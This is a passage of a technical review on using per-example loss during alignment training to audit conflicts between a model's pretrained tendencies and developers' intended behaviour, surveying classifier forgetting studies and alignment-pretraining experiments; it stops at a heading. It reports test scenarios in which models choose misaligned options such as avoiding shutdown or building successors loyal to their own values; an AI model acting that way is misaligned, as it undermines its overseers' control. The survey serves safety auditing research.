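# Per-example loss during alignment training as an audit of conflicts with a model's pretrained tendencies

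## The proposal and the terms it needs

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers use examples to try to make it behave as they intend, such as refusing certain requests or admitting when it does not know something. For each example, the training software computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model fits that example. Training is meant to reduce this number. Developers mostly watch the average loss over many examples, but one proposal for safety auditing is to keep the loss for each example as well. An auditor checking the model for unsafe tendencies would look for examples that the model fitted slowly, fitted but later stopped fitting, or never fitted, and would take them as signs of where tendencies from earlier training conflict with what the developers want.

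Most of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, such as choosing training data or improving mathematical reasoning. Applying their results to the proposal therefore often requires an inference that the studies did not test.

### What training records about each example

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model processes hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, and the software repeatedly adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with treaties, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model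 further trained as an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on demonstrations, each made of a prompt and an intended response. It uses the same loss function as pretraining, but Lambert explains that developers normally mask the prompt so that only the response contributes to the loss.

The loss on a single token, in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Suppose the prompt is a request for help with a burglary and the demonstration is a refusal. If the model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.02, the loss on that token is 3.91 nats. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats.

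The loss of the whole example is the average over its target tokens, so it can hide a large change in a single token. Suppose the refusal is 40 tokens long, and training raises the probability of its first token from 2% to 90%. Suppose also that each of the other 39 tokens has a loss of 0.1 nats throughout, since the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun. The example's loss then falls by less than a tenth of a nat, from 0.195 to 0.100.

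The changes from real fine-tuning can be about as concentrated. *The Imitation Game* (2026), a study of training on reasoning about code, checked how the base model ranked the tokens that a fine-tuned model chose. The chosen token was the base model's top-ranked token at 78.9% of positions and fell outside its top three at only 5.5%. The tasks were reasoning and mathematics, so these figures may not carry over to refusals. Still, an auditor who stores only the average loss for each example could easily miss the few tokens where the training conflicts with the model's pretrained tendencies.

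An example's losses at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) make up its loss trajectory. The learned step is the training step after which the example stays correctly fitted. A forgetting event is a change from correct to incorrect between two successive measurements, and a never-fitted example is one that is still wrong when training ends. The last three terms depend on a chosen criterion for "correct", such as a loss below some threshold or a sampled answer that a classifier counts as a refusal. Such labels can be misleading. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), average reward on prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable in reinforcement learning still rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the "learnable" group.

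Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. Each pair's preference margin is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability since then, minus the increase in the rejected response's. The loss falls as this margin grows. At the first step, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, whatever the model's tendencies are. An auditor can therefore detect a contrary tendency only from how the DPO loss changes later, unless they also store the two responses' probabilities separately. An SFT loss, by contrast, can show before any training that the model gives the intended response a low probability.

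In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. There is no target text, so the token loss described above can't be computed. The nearest substitute is a success rate. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for each prompt as the share of correct answers among several samples. This makes it possible to see a drop from 16 correct answers out of 16 to 12 out of 16, which a single right-or-wrong test might miss.

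Their experiments used group-relative methods, which compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This is a problem for the proposal because a tendency strong enough to keep the intended response out of every sample would produce a success rate of zero, and training on that prompt would then give the model no reward-driven push to change. The record is also incomplete. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* points out that prompts with uniform scores stop contributing, so the prompts present late in training may not be the same as those present early on.

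An "alignment example" is any demonstration, preference pair or rewarded prompt meant to teach intended behaviour. The target behaviour is what developers want the examples to produce.

### Dispositions from pretraining

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) says that alignment "does not begin from a blank slate". A pretrained disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way that a model acquires during pretraining, before alignment training. Marks and colleagues proposed one account of these tendencies, the persona selection model, in 2026. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant.

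*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that pretraining text can set a disposition. Tice, Radmard and colleagues built four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The "unfiltered" model got ordinary web text. For the "filtered" model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other documents. The remaining two models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

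The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model chooses between building a successor loyal to its developers and building one loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on more than 250,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices by the post-trained models with no system prompt.

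| Model | Article scenarios: base | After SFT and DPO | Textbook scenarios: base | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Added misaligned AI | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Added aligned AI | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Before alignment training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 35.5 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model on the article scenarios. After alignment training the gap was 21.7 points, about three fifths of its original size. That fraction depends on the prompt. The base models' prompts began by stating that the model was an AI. When the post-trained models got a system prompt stating the same, the unfiltered model chose badly 41.0% of the time and the model trained on the documents 12.4%, a gap about four fifths of the original size.

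The model with added misaligned documents started as the worst of the four but ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added the misaligned documents only in a final stretch of continued pretraining, the rate was 73.5% in the base model and still 45.7% after SFT and DPO, well above the unfiltered model's. So the size of a pretrained disposition does not by itself determine how much of it alignment training removes.

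The study is not a good test of the loss proposal because it measured choices between two options and reported no loss for individual alignment examples. Its safety data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while its test scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking, so few of the examples may have opposed the disposition being measured. The study also trained each variant only once and used no reinforcement learning.

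The revised *Alignment Pretraining* found that the models did not drift back toward their earlier misalignment rates after training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. An earlier abstract, posted on the Alignment Forum, had reported such a drift after harmless fine-tuning. A good starting point did not prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow harmful data. All four models showed it after fine-tuning on material such as bad medical advice.

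The effect looks weaker in a larger model with a different kind of later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) fine-tuned a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The models still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, though with smaller differences. Good and bad documents produced no consistent difference on chat tests, and the averages on agent tests did not differ significantly. A disposition that appears in answers to questions close to the training text may be hard to detect in other settings.

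It can also be invisible in ordinary tests and still matter for the next round of training, which is perhaps the best reason to want a signal from training itself. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and finished pretraining copies of it on different sets of 500 million tokens. After identical SFT, the copy that ended on safety text and the one that ended on web text were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. Identical DPO then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. Lu and colleagues measured refusals but did not examine whether the two copies' loss records had differed during training.

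### Conflict, and the four premises

A conflict is a case in which a pretrained disposition favours a response that the target behaviour rules out. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced something very close to such a conflict. Their models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. This midtraining came between pretraining and SFT, so the motivation was a late addition to the pretrained model. The researchers then taught both models the task using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model only through small added matrices. The 8,192 demonstrations were all cases in which following the charter and maximising profit meant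 choosing the same crew. When the two later required different crews, the charter model chose by the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose by profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the charter model's demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit against the charter. The model's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A test of the loss proposal would need conflicting examples that are known in advance, as these are, but Baines and colleagues report final choices and no loss trajectories.

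As an argument, the proposal has four premises:

Premise 1: A conflict raises an alignment example's loss or delays its fall.

Premise 2: An auditor can tell this effect apart from the other causes of a high or slowly falling loss.

Premise 3: Examples without the signal are free of conflict.

Premise 4: The flagged examples predict how the model behaves outside its training data.

Part of the claim about raised loss is true almost by definition. SFT loss measures how improbable the intended response is under the model, so a disposition that makes the response improbable also makes its initial loss high. Whether that loss is also slow to fall is an empirical question. If 164 examples out of 8,192 can reverse a model's choices, as in the charter experiment, a model may learn conflicting examples rather quickly. The next four sections address this question, moving from learning speed and forgetting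 in classifiers to alignment examples that models learn slowly, never fit, or forget after later training.

Conflict is hard to tell apart from other causes of high loss, because unfamiliar style also makes text improbable. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports on fine-tuning one model, Qwen3-32B, on transcripts of four AI systems doing computer tasks, with all other settings equal. The final loss was 0.183 on DeepSeek-V3.2's transcripts and between 0.063 and 0.070 on the other three sets, and the gap did not close with more training. The paper attributes the gap to a mismatch between DeepSeek-V3.2's habits and what Qwen3-32B already tended to produce. This is a pretrained tendency of a sort, but nothing about it suggests a conflict over values. The section "Other reasons an example can have a high loss" covers this and the other explanations.

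Without the premise about unflagged examples, a loss record could still find some conflicts, but it could never clear a dataset or a model. For example, a charter-following model and a profit-seeking model can both perfectly fit the demonstrations on which charter and profit agreed. Strictly speaking, neither model has a conflict with any of those demonstrations, but the two behave differently as soon as charter and profit favour different actions. An auditor presumably wants assurance about those cases too. The evidence is in "Low loss without the intended disposition".

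The signal would be worth collecting if it predicted how the model behaves outside training. It has to be compared with ordinary behavioural tests and with training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The best-known of these methods are influence functions, which make the estimate from gradients and curvature. The two sections on attribution and the one on the signals as a safety audit make that comparison.

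## Forgetting events and learning speed in classifiers

The idea of judging an example by its history during training comes from work on classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Researchers already knew that a network can lose an old task while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) asked whether something similar happens within a single task. Networks train on one small batch of examples at a time, so each batch is in effect a small new task, and fitting it may undo some of what the network learned from earlier batches.

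### Counting forgetting events

Let $a_i^t$ be 1 if the network labels example $i$ correctly after training step $t$, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a drop from $a_i^t = 1$ to $a_i^{t+1} = 0$, and a learning event is the reverse. Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network gets it right at some point and never gets it wrong afterward. When ranking examples, they treat those the network never gets right as forgotten infinitely often.

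Suppose five successive measurements of one example are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means the network classified it correctly. The example has a learning event at the second measurement, a forgetting event at the fourth and another learning event at the fifth. The forgetting event makes it forgettable, even though the network ends up classifying it correctly. An example with the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has the same learned step, the fifth measurement, but it is unforgettable because it has no forgetting events. Late learning and frequent forgetting are therefore different signals. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between when an example was first learned and its number of forgetting events was only 0.56.

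Checking every example after every step would take too much compute, so Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it appeared in a batch. The resulting count of forgetting events is a lower bound, since the network can forget an example and relearn it between two appearances.

They used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), permuted MNIST (the same digits with the pixels rearranged in one fixed random order) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes). They then removed examples, starting with those that had the fewest forgetting events, and retrained networks from scratch on the rest.

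| Dataset | Unforgettable examples | Share removable with little or no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | up to 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | up to 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | up to 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6% | about 8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing 35% of the examples in this order lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas accuracy fell quickly when Toneva and colleagues removed examples at random. When they removed blocks of 5,000 examples, accuracy fell more for blocks with more forgetting events, except among the most forgotten examples. Some of those seemed to do harm, and Toneva and colleagues suspected that they were outliers or had wrong labels.

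When the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 were randomly changed, the mislabelled examples were the most forgotten, and none were unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. A similar effect occurs in CIFAR-100 without changing any labels. Its 36 most forgotten images all appear in the training set more than once under different labels, such as one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". The network could not predict both labels for the same image, so it kept forgetting one of them.

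This is encouraging for the loss proposal because contradictory training signals do show up in the records of individual examples. But other problems can produce the same pattern. When Toneva and colleagues kept the labels unchanged and added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting events looked much the same as with wrong labels. A high count could mean that the label was wrong or that the image was unreadable.

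The forgetting counts were consistent across runs, with an average correlation of 0.89 between different random seeds. When Toneva and colleagues scrambled the updates so that a network changed at random, it forgot any given example at most twice.

### Averages in place of counts

A forgetting event records only whether the answer crossed from right to wrong. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, kept the probability itself. For each example they recorded the probability of the correct label at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Its mean over the epochs is the example's confidence, and its standard deviation is the example's variability:

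$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\bigr)^2}$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs and $p_e(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability of the correct label $y_i$ for input $x_i$ after epoch $e$. If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, confidence is 0.55 and variability is 0.30. If they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, confidence is 0.075 and variability is 0.025.

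Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a "data map" with three regions. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, as in the second calculation, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability, as in the first calculation.

Swayamdipta and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa-large, a language model that was already pretrained, unlike the networks in the forgetting study. They fine-tuned it for five or six epochs on tasks such as WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which of two names or nouns fits a blank in a sentence. They also trained fresh copies on different thirds of the WinoGrande data. The most ambiguous third gave 78.7% accuracy on WinoGrande's validation questions and 87.6% on a separately written test. A random third gave 73.3% and 85.6%,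 and the full dataset gave 79.7% and 86.0%. The third with the most forgetting events gave 75.5% and 84.8%, slightly worse than the random third on the separate test.

When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of the training examples, accuracy stayed at chance level. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples was enough for training to succeed.

The hard-to-learn region matters more to an auditor because a persistent conflict should put an example there. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy to learn, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence, and a simple classifier using confidence alone separated them perfectly from unflipped examples on a balanced test set. The researchers then ran the classifier on the original data, and two of them relabelled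 a mix of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the existing labels. Of the flagged examples, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, were mislabelled or too ambiguous to judge, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples.

That is useful for detecting bad data, but it is also a reason for caution about the proposal. If an alignment dataset behaves the same way, many of its hard-to-learn examples will be annotator mistakes or cases where reasonable annotators disagree. Some SNLI examples have several human labels, and people tended to disagree on those where the model's confidence was low.

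Confidence and variability need several epochs of training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that works after only a few. Their error L2-norm score, or EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t,x)-y\rVert_2$$

In this formula, $p(w_t,x)$ is the list of class probabilities from a network with weights $w_t$, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With three classes, a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is correct gives an error of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), whose length is 0.37. The largest possible length is $\sqrt{2}$, which occurs when the network assigns probability 1 to a wrong class, whereas loss has no upper limit.

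The expectation is an average over training runs. Paul and colleagues used ten because scores from a single network worked less well, and *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) treats such variation between runs as a basic problem for difficulty scores. Using these averages, they removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. When they trained on 40% of the data, the best subset also left out roughly the 500 highest-scoring examples, and it left out more when they added wrong labels. A replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirmed the results overall but not those for a related score computed from gradients before training.

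*When Less is More* (2023) applies EL2N directly to text by averaging the length of the error vector over the tokens in a sequence, with each token in the vocabulary as a class.

### Separating mislabelled examples from rare ones

None of these scores says why an example is hard. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, distinguish three reasons. The label may be wrong. The example may be rare, with few others like it in the data. Or it may be complex, meaning that it comes from a group that takes more data or a more complicated rule to learn. All three kinds can be slow to learn, but only wrong labels are errors. Their method adds a second stage of training:

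1. Split the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly. For each example, note the learned step, which Maini and colleagues call the first-split learning time.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, and after every epoch test it on A.
4. For each example in A, note the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again. This is the second-split forgetting time. Some examples never reach it.

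The second stage helps separate mislabelled pictures from unusual ones because of what B contains. Suppose A includes a photograph of an ordinary truck labelled "frog". The network usually fits this label late, because its other truck photographs push it towards "truck" and it has to memorise the exception. It may also be late to fit a correctly labelled truck photographed from an odd angle, because little else in A helps it recognise the picture. Both pictures therefore look slow to learn in the first stage. In the second stage, the network trains on B instead, which contains more than two thousand correctly labelled trucks. Each update on those trucks pushes its answer for the mislabelled truck away from "frog", but barely affects its answer for the odd-angled truck, because hardly anything in B resembles that picture.

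The network retains complex examples longest because the second-stage data, B, contains correctly labelled examples from the same difficult group, and training on them keeps its answers right. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this ordering for a simplified linear model. With high probability, at some point in the second stage the model has forgotten the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. If training continues indefinitely, it forgets the rare one too.

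Experiments with real images broadly agreed with the theory. Maini and colleagues built a dataset from CIFAR-100 with some subgroups of 500 images and others of about 30. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but forgetting time depended on it very little. They also mixed simple digits with more complex photographs and mislabelled a tenth of each. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled images much sooner.

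They also compared how well different measures find deliberately mislabelled examples. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a measure ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
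| Learned step | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of first-stage epochs correct | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average first-stage confidence | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |

The poor results for forgetting events look surprising because mislabelled images were forgotten most often in the 2018 experiment. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks often learn mislabelled examples so late that little time remains to forget them. Differences in the training set-up may also matter. An auditor who ranked examples by forgetting events alone could put those that took longest to fit near the bottom of the list.

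The table also weakens the case for a second stage if the only aim is to find wrong labels. Average confidence scored slightly higher than Maini and colleagues' measure on CIFAR-10, and the share of correct epochs did on CIFAR-100, although they describe their measure as the best across all the datasets. The advantage of forgetting time is that it doesn't single out rare examples. Removing late-learned examples from CIFAR-10 hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, because many of the late-learned ones were unusual but valuable. Removing quickly forgotten examples from the noisy version improved accuracy.

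The method is sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, the network fits B without forgetting much of A, which leaves too little forgetting to rank examples by. If it is very high, the network may forget everything. The method also has trouble with mislabelled examples from rare groups. B contains too few correctly labelled examples from such a group to overturn the wrong label, so the network forgets the mislabelled example about as slowly as any other rare example.

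One of their smaller experiments comes closest to what the proposed audit is meant to find. They trained a network to tell horses from airplanes and looked at which training images it forgot first in the second stage. These included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The labels were correct, but the network had apparently come to rely on background colour, which was misleading for these images. The quickly forgotten examples therefore exposed an unwanted tendency in the model rather than an error in the data. However, someone had to look at the images to tell the difference, and the network had learned the tendency from the training images themselves.

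### What carries over to language models

Most of these networks started from random weights, so they had no pretrained tendencies. A label could conflict only with other training examples or with what the network had learned from them. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained two versions of BERT, an early language model, to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. One version was pretrained and the other started from random weights. Of the examples that each version learned, the pretrained one forgot 3.0% at least once and the other forgot 9.9%. On a biomedical dataset, the figures were 16.9% and 26.0%. A pretrained model may therefore give an auditor fewer forgetting events to examine.

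Slow learning was the more reliable signal. When Tänzer and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels, BERT first learned the general pattern, then barely improved for several epochs before it began to memorise the wrong labels. During the middle phase, its predictions matched the wrong labels less often than random guesses would have. A detector that only grouped examples by training loss found the changed labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 90% in every experiment. The randomly initialised copy had no such middle phase. A pretrained model can therefore take a long time to fit a contradictory example, and the example's loss stays high until it does.

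These results support the premise that conflict raises loss or delays its fall, but only for one kind of conflict. Each wrong label in these experiments was an isolated exception to what the rest of the dataset taught. Alignment examples usually agree with one another but may contradict the model's earlier training. With thousands of consistent refusal demonstrations, for example, learning each one helps the model fit the rest. The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how much this could matter, since a small but consistent set of conflicting demonstrations reversed most of the model's choices. BERT's slowness to fit scattered errors is therefore little evidence of how long a disposition would delay the learning of a large, consistent set of examples.

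Work on spurious correlations is somewhat closer. These are patterns that predict the right label in most training examples without being the reason for it, like the green and blue backgrounds. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) used forgetting to identify minority examples, then fine-tuned two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet, on them. Both models became more robust on three difficult test sets. This suggests that forgettable examples can correct a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and an auditor would want to find such examples. It doesn't establish that the reliance came from pretraining.

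A second difference is the number of passes through the data. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Their ranking of examples by forgetting events was reasonably close to the final ranking after about 25 epochs and very stable after 75. Alignment runs often last one epoch. If the software measures an example only when it comes up in training, a single epoch gives one measurement per example, so there can be no forgetting events and variability is zero. The recorded loss also depends on when the example comes up. The thousandth refusal demonstration will probably have a lower loss than the first, whatever its content, because the model has already trained on 999 others.

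An auditor could instead test the same examples at regular checkpoints, though this would require more computation. The resulting record would resemble the second stage of Maini and colleagues' method more than the forgetting study, because after an example's single appearance all further training is on other data. An important difference is that their network had fitted every example before the second stage began, while a language model that has seen a demonstration once may never have fitted it.

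Text also lacks a natural equivalent of a correct label. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) extends confidence to language models by taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities at each epoch and averaging over the epochs. The geometric mean equals $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so this measure adds no information to the loss trajectory. Like the average loss, the geometric mean can hide a large change in one token. For the 40-token refusal described earlier, it rises only from 0.82 to 0.90.

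Marking sampled answers as right or wrong avoids that problem, but a model can guess correctly by chance. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts test questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of later training and incorrectly afterwards. A model that guesses at random both times will appear to forget a quarter of two-option questions. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate the number of changes due to chance from the model's accuracy and the number of options, and subtract it from the total. This corrects the overall rate, but an auditor of individual examples would need to know which questions changed by chance, and the correction cannot identify them. Sampling several answers to each prompt, as Qin and colleagues do in their reinforcement learning work, addresses this more directly.

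Data maps are still used, including for machine-written training data, which is now common in alignment. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compared human-written examples with ones written by Gemma 27B, a language model. The maps looked alike for sentiment classification, but on another classification task the human set had hard-to-learn examples and the synthetic set had none. A lack of hard-to-learn examples may therefore reflect who or what wrote the data.

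Pandia and colleagues also tested whether difficulty scores help choose training data for two newer models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection often worked as well as or better than picking the hardest examples by confidence, variability or three other scores. This differs from the RoBERTa result, but a score that doesn't help choose training data could still flag conflicts. To explain the result, they grouped the training examples by similarity and found that the difficult ones came from a narrower range of groups than a random sample did. The less representative the selected examples were, the lower the accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. If high-loss alignment examples cluster in the same way, an auditor who reads only the examples with the highest loss could see many versions of one problem and miss others.

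## Alignment examples that are learned slowly

Preference training tests whether conflict slows learning more directly than the classifier experiments do, because it starts from a pretrained model and uses real alignment data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how soon language models learned individual preference pairs during DPO and tested the effect of leaving out the pairs learned most slowly.

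### The learned step of a preference pair

Gao and colleagues count a pair as learned when its preference margin, multiplied by a constant β that developers choose for DPO, stays above 0.4. If $m_t$ is this scaled margin after training step $t$, the learned step is

$$\mathrm{LS}=\min\{\,s : m_t>0.4\ \text{for every}\ t>s\,\}$$

Suppose the scaled margin after steps 1 to 5 is 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The learned step is 3, because every later value is above 0.4. The 0.5 at step 2 doesn't count, because the margin then fell to 0.3.

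A scaled margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.513, compared with the 0.693 at which every pair starts. With a β of 0.01, the value in their training runs, reaching that margin requires the preferred response's log-probability to rise by 40 nats relative to the rejected one's. If both responses are 200 tokens long, it is enough for the preferred response to gain an average of 0.1 nats per token and the rejected one to lose the same amount. Two one-word answers would find the same threshold almost impossible to reach, so a very short pair could look slow regardless of its content.

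The learned step was calculated only on held-out pairs, which the model never trains on. This solves a problem with one-epoch training, where an example's recorded loss depends partly on when it comes up. But it also changes the meaning of the learned step, which for a held-out pair is the point at which training on *other* pairs has taught the model to favour the preferred response.

The main experiment used 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data each, for 40 runs in total. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and each model learned the pairs in a very similar order from run to run. An auditor could therefore expect roughly the same list of slow pairs after retraining with a different seed or sample.

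Finding the learned step exactly means testing the model after every update, which is expensive. Their cheaper substitute is validation loss:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a separate model on each half with DPO.
2. Calculate the loss of each pair under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

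For the four models, the correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was 0.92 to 0.93. This suggests that a full loss trajectory may add little to a single measurement at the end of training, at least for ranking held-out pairs.

### What the slow pairs contained

Gao and colleagues then built a training method, Selective DPO, that keeps only the pairs with the lowest validation loss and presents them from easy to hard. On UltraFeedback they kept half the pairs. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. Starting from Mistral 7B, the win rate was 12.5% with ordinary DPO and 28.9% with Selective DPO. Starting from Llama 3 8B, it was 15.5% and 25.3%. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since shuffling the easy ones gave similar results to sorting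 them.

Wrong labels probably don't explain why performance drops when training reaches the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K, a smaller and cleaner dataset, and trained Mistral 7B again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. Neither mixing random pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate prevented the drop.

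The result of the label test is evidence against most of the hard pairs being mislabelled, but many of them could still have been. If a quarter were mislabelled, swapping the labels on all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the hard pairs to the model's limited capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7K, starting with the easiest pairs, and estimated where performance peaked. The best share was about 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. This is some evidence that the main cause of difficulty is a lack of skill rather than conflict, since there is no obvious reason why a larger model's pretrained dispositions should conflict with fewer of the pairs.

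Nine example pairs, ranked by validation loss for Mistral 7B, illustrate the data. In the three easiest, the rejected response was written in a kind of baby talk, full of giggling and bouncing, and the preferred one was a plain answer. The three near the 60% mark had correct labels but needed particular skills, such as doing a sum with a 15-digit number or translating from Japanese into Filipino.

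The three hardest pairs were stranger. One prompt asked the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response did only that, while the preferred one also described the scenery of the Inside Passage. Another prompt asked the model to choose between three options about World Cup tickets. The rejected response was "Yes." and the preferred one was a gushing speech about passports. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as probably mislabelled, unlike the rest of the data, or conceptually complex.

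So two of the hardest pairs rewarded roughly the kind of response that the easiest pairs penalised. This looks like a conflict within the dataset, much like the wrong labels in the classifier experiments. Validation loss is well suited to finding conflicts of this kind, but much less suited to finding conflicts with pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model tends to flatter users, and 5,000 preference pairs consistently favour candid answers. A model trained on half of them will probably learn to favour candour, and will then have a low loss on the other half. A stray pair that favours flattery will have a high loss. The method would therefore flag the one example that agrees with the model's pretrained tendency and miss the thousands that conflict with it.

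It would not help much to measure loss very early in training, before learning from some examples lowers the loss on others, because every DPO pair starts at the same loss.

### Slow pairs can still be useful

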